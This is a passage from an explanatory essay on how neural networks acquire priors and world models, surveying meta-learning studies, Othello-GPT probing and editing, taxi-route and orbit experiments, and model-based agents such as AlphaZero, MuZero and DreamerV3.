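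Sutton restated his position in a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", but he objects that a language model's weights never change once people are using it. He thinks this can't work because the world is far more complicated than any agent, so an agent can have only a rough model of it and has to keep adjusting that model to whichever part of the world it is in.

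Sutton and Karpathy are closer than their slogans suggest. Sutton expects owners of intelligent robots to copy an experienced robot and let the copies keep learning, rather than train each one from scratch. Those copies would begin with far more knowledge than a zebra does. Karpathy wants pretraining as a starting point for reinforcement learning. They still disagree about whether text written by people is a good place to start and how much a system can rely on fixed weights.

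### Comparing the processes

Patel compared how much a model retains from pretraining with how much it stores from its context window. Llama 3 was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the 70-billion-weight version has room in its weights for about 0.07 bits per token. For each token in its context window, the same model stores 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy likened what is in the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory.

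Those figures measure how much is stored, not how much is learned. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token can add at most 17 bits of new information. The model computes nearly all of the 320 kilobytes stored for that token using knowledge it already had.

| Process | What changes, and towards what | Feedback | What one step can pass on | Starting point | Does it stop at deployment? |
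|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Genes, towards more surviving offspring | One overall result per animal | A slight shift in how common each gene is | The parents' genomes, up to 750 megabytes each in humans | No |
| An animal's lifetime | Connections in the brain, towards satisfying drives and probably towards better predictions | A constant stream from the senses and the body | Unknown; perhaps 1.2 billion small updates in 20 years | Genome and development, plus culture in humans | No |
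| Research on designs | Architecture, training method and data, towards better test scores | Results of trial runs | Anything from one setting to a whole new design | Existing designs, code and data | No, but changes reach only later models |
| Pretraining | Weights, towards better prediction of the next token | An error for every token and a correction for every weight | On average, room for 0.07 bits per token in Llama 3 | Usually random weights | Usually |
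| In-context learning | Temporary activity; the weights stay fixed | Whatever the text contains, including corrections | At most 17 bits of new information per token in Llama 3 | The trained weights | No, but the context is temporary |

Pretraining works most like a lifetime of learning, because it gets detailed feedback at every step and can store far more than a genome. Its result is most like that of evolution, because the network then starts each new task with fixed weights and an ability to learn quickly. No row of the table fully matches another, and I would not expect one mapping to serve for every question. When counting how much data each uses, the important fact is that pretraining begins from random weights, so the network has to get anything an animal would inherit from its design or its training data.

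### One kind of fitting

The neuroscientists Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct-fit to nature* that evolution, brains and artificial networks all work by blind fitting, which would make the two sides of the analogy less different than they look in the table. Natural selection produces a wing without understanding flight. In the same way, they argue, a brain or a network adjusts millions of connections until its behaviour suits its surroundings, without finding the simple rules a scientist would look for.

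Such a learner does well on new cases that lie among the ones it has seen (*interpolation*) and badly on cases far outside them (*extrapolation*). With enough varied data, interpolation covers most of what the learner will meet. One of their examples is FaceNet, a network that learned to recognise faces from 200 million images of 8 million people and could then tell apart people who weren't in the training set. They argue that if the training images left out East Asian faces, the network would be worse at recognising those faces, as people often are with faces from groups they seldom see. They also predict that training it on about 5,000 people, roughly as many as a person knows by sight, would make it perform more like a human.

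If Hasson and colleagues are right, learning from enormous amounts of data isn't a flaw, because evolution and brains do it too. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* applies the same idea to how chicks learn to see. But describing both evolution and individual learning as fitting to data doesn't tell us which of them produced a particular expectation. The chicks raised among teleporting objects kept an expectation that didn't match anything in their own lives. If it came from fitting, the data came from their ancestors' surroundings.

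### Installing a prior by training

Researchers can test Buckman's mapping by using gradient descent in place of evolution. They first train a network to be a better learner, then see how much data it needs to learn something new. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, did this with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" allows AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on.

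They began with a program that invents such languages by combining a few basic operations, favouring short definitions. In each of 25,000 episodes, they drew a language from the program and trained a copy of the network on some of that language's strings. They tested the copy on other strings from the same language, and adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better. This is meta-learning, as in the experiments where evolution selected starting weights for balancing a pole, but it uses gradient descent instead of selection.

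The test used 56 formal languages from an earlier study by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi, who had built a Bayesian learner for them. A Bayesian learner weighs each possible rule by how simple it is and how well it explains the data. The meta-trained network needed about as many examples as the Bayesian learner to do equally well, while an ordinary network with the same architecture needed about ten times as many. The meta-trained network also took at most five minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian learner took up to seven days.

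The benefit for real language was much smaller. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on 8.6 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children, then measured perplexity, which is lower when a network is better at predicting the next word. The meta-trained network scored 19.66 and the ordinary one 19.75, a difference of half a percent. The meta-trained network handled deep nesting better, as in "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", and its advantage was often bigger when both networks got less text. The small gain doesn't show that children inherit little that helps with language, because a prior about strings of letters may be the wrong prior for English. McCoy and Griffiths say they don't offer meta-learning as an account of how people got their biases.

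Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, doubt that meta-training gives a network a preference for simple rules. They found that meta-training on one well-chosen language could help as much as meta-training on 5,000. If the network had learned a prior over languages, training on only one should have made it predict that language everywhere and do terribly on others. They conclude that meta-training gives the network useful mechanisms, such as a counter. The benefit disappeared when they used a type of network that can't easily develop a counter. If they are right, the meta-training installed a scaffold of general machinery more than any expectation about which languages are likely.

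Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* that a true prior influences a learner throughout, whereas McCoy and Griffiths changed only the starting weights and then stopped training on the small datasets after 6 to 15 passes. With about 50 passes, the network began to memorise its examples and got worse at predicting new strings. Tarshish and colleagues also object that the scoring covered only the 25 most frequent strings, many of which the network had already seen.

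To show the difference, Well and colleagues used the language in which some number of As is followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 As, the meta-trained network correctly predicted where a string should end for up to 38 As, but beyond that it predicted the end too early. With 100,000 training strings, it was correct for up to 45 As. The Bayesian learner had found the rule, so it would be right for any number.

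This dispute is partly about what "prior" means. Starting weights that favour some conclusions are a prior in the broad sense of an inductive bias. The network also generalised to strings more than twice as long as any it had trained on, so it had done more than memorise. But its bias wore off with further training, unlike the chicks' expectation about hidden objects. Hasson and colleagues would also predict the failure beyond 38 if the network had fitted its data without finding the rule.

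### Learning from text with fixed weights

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich follow Buckman's mapping more closely, though they don't cite it as their reason. In their preprint, gradient descent supplies only the ability to learn, and all learning about real language happens in the context window.

The network has about 300 million weights and predicts text one byte at a time. Its training data contain no natural language. Each training sequence comes from a new "synthetic language", a small random machine with between 8 and 32 hidden numbers. The machine updates these numbers from one another by randomly chosen rules, usually with a little noise, and at each step it outputs a byte that depends on only eight of them. Some numbers update at every step and others less often, so the output has both short and long patterns.

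Each machine is a tiny world with a state and a transition function but no actions, and the network is shown only part of the state. Memorising a machine does not help, because the network is never trained on the same one twice. It can reduce its error only by getting better at working out unfamiliar rules from the sequence so far. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained the network on 150 billion bytes of the machines' output.

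They then fixed the weights and gave the network Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Guessing uniformly among the 256 possible values of the next byte takes 8 bits per byte. After a million bytes of context, about 200,000 words of English, the network needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. Two bits is equivalent to choosing between four equally likely options. The scores aren't directly comparable across languages, because an English letter usually takes one byte and a Chinese character three.

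The network could handle other material with the same weights. It needed fewer bits per byte than PPMd, a standard compression method, on source code (1.54 against 1.82), DNA (1.94 against 2.09) and four other kinds of data. After 8,192 examples of comparing three-digit numbers, it picked the larger number 97% of the time when one was half the other, and 68% when they differed by a fifteenth. People also find close numbers harder to compare.

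These results show that a network can acquire a broad ability to learn from sequences without being trained on any real ones, but they are weaker evidence about language. Compression programs also predict text from what came before, and the preprint doesn't compare the network's predictions with theirs on the Wikipedia articles. Predicting bytes well doesn't require knowing what an article is about, and the network still predicts less well than modern language models. Some information about real text also entered through the design, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the settings of their random machines by how well the network then did on natural language, which is a little like selection in evolution.

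At 16 bits each, the network's weights take up about 590 megabytes, which would just fit in a human genome that encoded nothing else. So a general ability to learn sequences can be small enough for an animal to inherit, at least in principle.

We still don't know how much of the million-fold gap between child and model such a talent could close. A tenfold reduction in data on formal languages leaves most of the gap, and the reduction on English was slight. A more direct test would train two networks on the amount of speech a child hears, one starting from the weights that Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich produced and the other from random weights. If the first needed only a small fraction of the data to reach the same level, much of ordinary pretraining would be doing what evolution did for the child. If both needed nearly as much, the problem would be either those particular starting weights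 or gradient descent as a learning method.

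## Do trained networks form world models that nobody designed?

A network that predicts sequences well may have learned how the world that produced them works, or only which items tend to follow which. The theorem that general agents contain world models can't settle which is true of a particular network, since no network is known to be as competent as the theorem requires. Researchers therefore examine what a network represents internally, or give it tasks that it should fail if it has no world model.

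### Othello from a list of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and every trapped disc flips to the player's colour. One move can therefore flip many discs, and the flips affect which moves are legal next.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. The network, Othello-GPT, started from random weights. Its data were lists of moves written in 60 symbols, one for each square that is empty at the start of the game. Nothing in the data or the design indicated that the symbols stand for squares, that some squares are neighbours, or that discs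 flip.

One version of the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then removed every game that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings and trained a new network on the rest. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time, so memorising doesn't explain the low error rates.

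They then looked for the board inside the network using *probes*, small classifiers trained to extract a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the activity, while a nonlinear probe has an extra layer and can do some computation itself. The nonlinear probes classified each square as empty, black or white. At the best layer, they got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Linear probes got at least 20% wrong.

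### Why an edit is better evidence than a reading

The probe result is weak evidence by itself. The list of moves determines the board, so any activity that preserves the list also contains the board in a sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Othello-GPT, where the nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself instead of finding it in the network's activity. The same kind of probe could not compute the board from an untrained network's random activity, which counts against that explanation. But even an accurate probe shows only a correlation, since the network could represent the board without using it to choose moves.

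Li and colleagues therefore edited the board that the probe read from the network's activity. They paused the network partway through its computation and used gradient descent to change its activity, instead of its weights, in small steps until the probe read one chosen disc as having the other colour. Then they let the computation continue and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per case without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both missing legal moves and illegal ones.

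They repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the most convincing part of the experiment, because the network can't have memorised what to do on a board that never occurs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the original finding to discovering that somebody who calls out legal moves has laid out the game in two kinds of seed. Using the probe is like finding the seeds, and making the edit is like swapping a seed and hearing a different move called.

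### My discs and your discs

A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reported a simpler representation in the same network. It records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether the disc is black or white. A disc that is "mine" at one move is "yours" at the next, so a weighted sum that ignores whose turn it is can't separate black from white. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty", the probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

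This largely removes the worry that the probe, rather than the network, computed the board state. It also makes editing easier, because adding a single fixed pattern of activity is enough to turn "yours" into "mine". This edit reduced errors from 2.72 per case to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

A record of the board is knowledge of the current state, which Richens and colleagues don't count as a world model. However, the network must also compute what each move changes. Nanda and colleagues found that it represents which discs the latest move flipped, and that editing this information changes the predicted moves. These flips are the effect of an action on a state, although the network recomputes them from the whole list of moves each time instead of updating a stored board. Nobody has shown that it looks ahead to boards the game has not yet reached.

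They also found that the network's internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes reached the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board was readable, and this happened more often as the board filled up. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a few shortcuts may be enough to predict them. Yet editing the internal board still changed the predictions in late positions, so the network seems to use both the shortcuts and the board.

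The original experiments used a network with only 25 million weights. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the work on seven kinds of model, including the language models LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reported stronger support for the claim that such models learn the board. Even a transformer with a single layer forms a linear representation of the board, according to an earlier finding described in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

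*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) probed the original network again and compared the results with a stricter standard: the accuracy someone would reach by remembering where each player had placed discs, without working out any flips. That person would still be right about many squares. The linear probe for black and white fell below this standard, so its 74.5% accuracy is no evidence that the network computes flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" was right about 98.6% of squares, which closes 92% of the gap between the standard and perfect accuracy.

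### Plans in an agent without an explicit model

Othello-GPT predicts moves without trying to win, but the agent studied in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) has a goal. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which it must push four boxes onto four targets in a grid of 64 squares. It can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The agent learned from rewards over 250 million moves, and no part of it was designed to predict the game.

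Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent that plans would represent, for every square, whether it will step there later and from which direction, and whether it will push a box off that square and which way. They trained linear probes to read both predictions from the 32 numbers that each layer holds for that square. These probes did far better than probes trained on the puzzle itself, so the information came from the agent's own processing. The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when a shorter route turned out to be blocked. Making the agent wait five moves before acting improved the routes.

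The edits tested whether the agent follows these routes. Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk either a short or a long way round. They added activity meaning "never step here" along the short route, and activity representing the direction of the long route at its entrance. The agent took the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited, compared with about 30% for random edits of the same size. Edits to make it push a box the long way worked less often, in 56%, 73% and 81% of cases in the three layers, compared with 32%, 31% and 4% for random edits.

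This is good evidence for an implicit world model, because the readings describe where boxes will go and the agent acts on them. It is less clear whether the agent could predict the result of an action it would never choose. The evidence that it evaluates its plans also comes mostly from individual examples.

The network that formed these plans already had some structure built in. Its designers had given each layer an 8 × 8 grid of activity that matched the puzzle square for square, shared weights across squares, and let the network compute three times before every move. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in any environment.

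### Grid cells that came partly from the designers

In *Vector-Based Navigation Using Grid-Like Representations in Artificial Agents*, Andrea Banino and colleagues (2018) trained a network to take the speed and turning of a simulated rat and report the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. Some of the network's units came to fire in a pattern much like that of a rat's grid cells. The researchers had not trained the network to produce that pattern, so learning to navigate seemed to be enough to produce it.

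In reply, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained many such networks with different settings (*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, 2022). Most learned to track position, but few developed grid units. Whether the pattern appeared depended heavily on choices that had little to do with navigation, such as the shape and width of the areas where the simulated place cells fire.

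Those choices matter because they can shape what the network learns. If a designer makes each simulated place cell active at one spot and suppressed in a ring around it, the size of the ring sets a distance. A network with limited capacity can approximate many such cells at once with repeating waves whose spacing matches that distance. Gradient descent produces the grid units, but the grid comes partly from a number that the designer wrote into the training target. This is easy to miss if one checks only the architecture and the starting weights.

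The dispute continued with *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, which defends the original approach, and a further reply by Schaeffer and others, both listed in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026). The practical lesson is to vary the designers' choices and check whether the result still appears. By that standard, the evidence for learning is stronger for the Othello board than for the grid units, because the board appears in several kinds of network and the training target contains only moves.

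### Taxi routes without a coherent map

An Othello player needs to know the whole board, but good predictions don't always require an accurate model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random makes legal moves more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full. Checking its predictions one at a time can't reveal that it has no model of the board.

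They designed two tests that check further ahead, based on a classic result about when two states differ. The *compression* test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network finds the continuations that are possible from one but not the other. In the corridor, "right, right" and "right, left, right, right" both take a robot that never slips from cell 1 to cell 3, so a network with a coherent model should allow the same continuations after both.

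Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southeast". One network trained on the shortest routes between real pick-up and drop-off points, a second on the shortest routes after street lengths were altered slightly at random, and a third on random wandering. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

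All three gave valid directions for 96% to 99% of new journeys, and the first found the shortest route 97% of the time. The other measures were very different (1 is a perfect score for compression and distinction):

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision and recall | Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
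| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 and 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 and 0.24 | 3% |
| Random wandering | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 and 1.00 | 100% |

A 1% chance of a detour at each turn reduced the first network's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. The third network was much less affected, but its share fell to 74% when 75% of turns were random detours.

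Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from each network's directions. Their program added a new street only when a route couldn't be drawn without it, yet even the third network's map contained streets running in impossible directions and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets. Random errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

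Some of these failures are less serious than they look. The tests treat a turn as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1%. A network trained only on shortest routes can correctly give a legal but pointless turn a lower probability than that, so part of its poor distinction score reflects how drivers behave rather than a mistake about the streets. The compression test is also strict. By its formal definition, a pair of sequences scores zero if the network allows even one continuation after one sequence but not the other. But neither point explains why detours caused so much trouble.

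*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) re-examined the third network by looking at its internal workings instead of the directions it gave. It reports a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan and attributes the impossible streets to how the network uses that map. Knowing the streets, keeping track of one's position and choosing the next turn are separate abilities, and a failure in any of them can produce a wrong route. The original conclusion that this network was far from recovering the street map therefore now seems wrong, although its navigation was still unreliable. The finding doesn't extend to the two networks trained on shortest routes.

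### Orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance, a law that also applies beyond orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits would also learn the force law behind them.

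Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, recorded as lists of positions. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it a little further to predict forces, using the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. Its force predictions for the remaining points were poor.

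For a larger test, they trained it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 systems and used a program to search for a short formula that fitted its answers. They did this for five random samples of systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. A simple method that received the true masses and positions led to the correct law in all five samples.

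A planet's own mass barely affects its path, so these orbits contain almost no information about it. That is a possible objection to the second test but not to the first, in which the researchers rescaled the forces in each system so that mass made no difference. In the larger test, they also supplied two force readings from every system. They repeated that test with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where mass does affect the paths, and still got the wrong law.

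These examples use a general method that Vafa and colleagues call an *inductive bias probe*. It tests how a network generalizes when it learns something new from very little data, without reading the network's activity. One of their test worlds is almost the same as the corridor, with five positions in a row and moves left, right or nowhere. They gave each position a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 labelled sequences, then checked the labels it gave to other sequences. If the network has a world model, it should give the same label to two sequences that end in the same position. Over many such labellings, it should also often give different labels to sequences that end in different positions.

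The transformer's moves in this corridor were always legal. On a scale from 0 for no useful tendency to 1 for a perfect one, it scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling positions apart. An older type of recurrent network scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same two measures. Pretraining didn't help the transformer on Othello. The pretrained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84.

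The Othello scores and the successful edits don't necessarily conflict, because the two methods test different things. A network may use the board to choose legal moves without relying on it when it learns a new task. The second score is also partly unfair. A network that represents the board square by square will naturally give similar answers for boards that differ by one disc, and this worsens its score. The first score doesn't have this problem, because it uses identical boards.

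### A coherent model or a collection of local rules

These results may mean that a network has one coherent model of its world that it uses for everything, or that it has many local rules, each good for certain situations. In the five-position test world, where a move into a wall is illegal, the coherent model would be the transition table. A local rule might be "after four lefts in a row, the next move can't be left", which is always true but doesn't apply to most sequences. Vafa and colleagues support the second reading for Othello and orbits. When they trained networks to report the Othello board, some of the reported boards were wrong but still had exactly the right legal moves, as if the networks had recovered only as much of the board as they needed.

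The difference between a world model and a collection of local facts is easy to overstate, because a street map is itself a collection of local facts about which intersection comes next in each direction. The map is coherent because the same facts apply however one got to the intersection. *World Modeling in Transformers* suggests looking for several complementary mechanisms instead of one self-contained model. Othello-GPT fits this suggestion, since it tracks the board but seems to take shortcuts near the end of a game.

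Which of the two a network learns depends partly on its training data. In the taxi study, the network trained on wandering routes did much better than those trained on sensible ones. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast between Li and colleagues' two Othello networks. The one trained on random games passed both tests, while the one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves on it. Expert players and taxi drivers avoid most of the moves available to them, so their records leave out much of the transition function.

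The amount of data matters too, because a network that can't memorise its data has to find regularities in it. Dividing the number of training tokens by the number of weights gives a rough measure of this pressure:

| Network | Training tokens per weight | Compression test |
|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games | 0.3 | poor |
| Taxi, altered lengths | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 1.3 | 0.10 |
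| Taxi, random wandering | 3.1 | 0.50 |
| Othello, random games | 48 | good |

The order is suggestive, but the networks with more data per weight mostly had more varied data too, so these five cases can't separate the two possible causes. The taxi networks certainly had more than enough capacity to store the street map. A list of Manhattan's 9,846 streets, with 29 bits for each street's two ends and direction, takes about 36 kilobytes, while the largest networks had 1.5 billion weights, or 3 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

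The orbit network was trained on about 180 tokens per weight and still didn't learn Newton's law, so pressure to compress isn't enough by itself. An ellipse is a very short description of an orbit. If the data contain only ellipses, there is little benefit in learning about forces, and with an R² above 0.9999, gradient descent has almost no error left to reduce. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that the outcome depends on how many past positions the network is given. With a long history it fits a curve, as Kepler did, but with a short one it learns something closer to Newton's model. That makes sense, because a few recent positions give a planet's location and velocity but make it hard to fit an ellipse, so a force law is an easier way to predict the next position.

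Changing the training target can help in a similar way. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a transformer on the taxi rides to predict its next internal state as well as the next turn, and the map implied by its routes was closer to the real one. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression scores on the same task from predicting several turns at once. These training targets make the world model less surprising, though, because training a network to predict its next internal state after a turn is close to training it to learn a transition function.

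Longer training can also replace memorised answers with a general method. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda and a different group of colleagues trained a small transformer on addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. It soon memorised the sums in its training data but got others wrong for thousands more passes through the data, so an early test would have suggested that it only memorised. By the time it became accurate on the other sums, it had built a general procedure based on rotation. A constant penalty on large weights favoured this procedure over the memorised answers, so pressure to compress contributed along with the extra training.

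### Tests of larger language models

Most of these networks were small and learned a single subject, so their failures are weak evidence about current language models. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two sets of clues meant the same thing, it often accepted different further statements after each, so it scored only 0.21 on compression. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments and force values for ten of them, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' guesses for the other 440 were poor. That test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced these three and GPT-4.

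*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models can use a structure that first appears in their context window. The models were given a random walk through an unfamiliar set of states and then had to use the layout behind it. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, did poorly even with worked examples. GPT-5 and Gemini models, which write out their reasoning before answering, did better, especially when the states formed a line like the corridor. The weights of these models are private, so the researchers couldn't probe or edit their activity and instead asked them to describe the layout in words. A correct description would show that a model can state the layout, but not that it uses the layout to predict the next step.

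## What is gained when engineers build the world model in?

Othello-GPT and the taxi networks had no component designed to predict the next state. Other systems have one. In some, engineers wrote the whole transition function, while in others they supplied a component that had to learn the function in training. Several of these systems play the same games, so comparing them gives some idea of how much each piece of built-in structure helps.

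### AlphaZero and the rules of the game

The most direct way to give the corridor robot a world model is to type in its transition tables. DeepMind did the equivalent for AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists what DeepMind built in. AlphaZero has the exact rules of each game, which it uses to work out the position after any series of moves, detect when a game is over and score the result. DeepMind also gave it a description of the board as a set of grids, and a method for exploring possible moves called Monte Carlo tree search.

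AlphaZero had to learn to judge moves and positions. Its network starts from random weights. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows moves that the network rates highly or that the search has seldom tried, until it reaches a new position, where the network estimates the result. The program averages these estimates and tends to play the moves it explored most. Gradient descent then brings the network's probabilities closer to the choices the search made, and its estimates closer to how the games ended. The next search therefore starts from better judgements.

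AlphaZero trained for nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, playing 44 million games of chess against itself. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, winning 28 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

Silver and colleagues described this as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disagreed in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which describes cognition as a function of innate algorithms, innate ways of representing things, innate knowledge and experience. A blank slate would have almost none of the first three, but AlphaZero starts with tree search, the layout of the board, the rules and convolutional layers, which share weights across squares. Marcus points out that these are more specific to board games than anything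 a person is born with. A person can learn a new game from an explanation, or play on a board of a different size, while AlphaZero would need reprogramming or retraining.

Marcus also thought this structure explained much of AlphaZero's success. An earlier DeepMind system had learned Atari video games from the screen, without rules or tree search. He suspected this system would have failed at Go, though nobody had published such a test. He expected DeepMind's results to get worse if it removed more of the built-in knowledge.

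Silver and colleagues had already removed two small built-in pieces while leaving the rules and the search in place. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game of Go. AlphaZero did not use this fact, and it still won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, though the two programs also differed in other ways. When the researchers replaced the grid that encodes chess moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost identical.

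### MuZero learns the rules

DeepMind removed the rules two years later. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which keeps tree search but learns the model it searches with. One part of its network turns the latest positions or screen images into a set of numbers called the hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third estimates the best moves and the eventual result from a hidden state. MuZero still gets a list of legal moves for the actual position. Its search can include illegal moves or continue past checkmate, but it learns not to predict illegal moves because they never occur in its training games.

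To train MuZero, the researchers take a stretch of recorded play, run the model five steps forward with the actions taken, and adjust all three parts so that the predicted rewards, moves and results match the recorded ones. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it at Go. With few changes, the same algorithm learned 57 Atari games and beat the best model-free system on 42 of them.

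Marcus therefore seems to have been wrong to expect that removing the rules would weaken the play, and that a system for both board games and video games would probably need more innate machinery than a system for either alone. MuZero wasn't a blank slate, though, because it kept the tree search, the convolutional layers and the board grids. Later work suggests that tree search may be needed more for training than for playing. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer to play very strong chess without looking ahead. But it learned from positions that another program, Stockfish, had already evaluated using search.

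MuZero's model is unusual for a world model because its hidden state only has to support good predictions of reward, moves and results, and doesn't have to describe the board or the screen. Suppose the corridor has patterned wallpaper, and the robot gets a reward for reaching cell 5. MuZero's hidden state could leave out the wallpaper and keep only what is needed to estimate how long the trip will take. This saves capacity, but the model would be little help if the robot then had to find a certain pattern. The 2019 version also predicts a single next hidden state for each action, so it can't represent a move that succeeds four times out of five as two separate outcomes.

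Schrittwieser and colleagues tested what the model and search contributed in the game Ms. Pac-Man. A similar network trained by a model-free method learned much more slowly than MuZero and reached a far lower score. But after training on Atari games, MuZero played well even with a single simulation per move, which amounts to no search. In these games, the model seems to have been most useful during training.

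### Dreamer practises in its own predictions

The Dreamer systems drop tree search and take this teaching role further. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced DreamerV3, and Nature published it as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025). It has a world model, an *actor* that chooses actions, and a *critic* that estimates how much reward will follow. Training repeats four steps while the agent continues to play:

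1. **Encode.** The agent stores what it has seen and done. An encoder compresses each stored image into a short code.
2. **Predict.** The world model takes the code, the action and its own memory, and learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the game continues. A decoder learns to rebuild the image from the code and the memory, which forces the code to keep most of what was in the image.
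3. **Imagine.** Starting from a stored moment, the actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the next code, and the actor chooses again. This continues for 16 steps without using the game or drawing any images.
4. **Improve.** The critic learns to estimate the total reward, including reward beyond the sixteenth step. The actor changes to favour actions that turned out better than the critic expected.

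Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.997, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 74% of its value and one 1,000 steps away counts for 5%. Many tasks take far longer than 16 steps, so the critic has to estimate most of the later rewards. When Dreamer plays, the actor chooses actions without running the model forward to compare plans.

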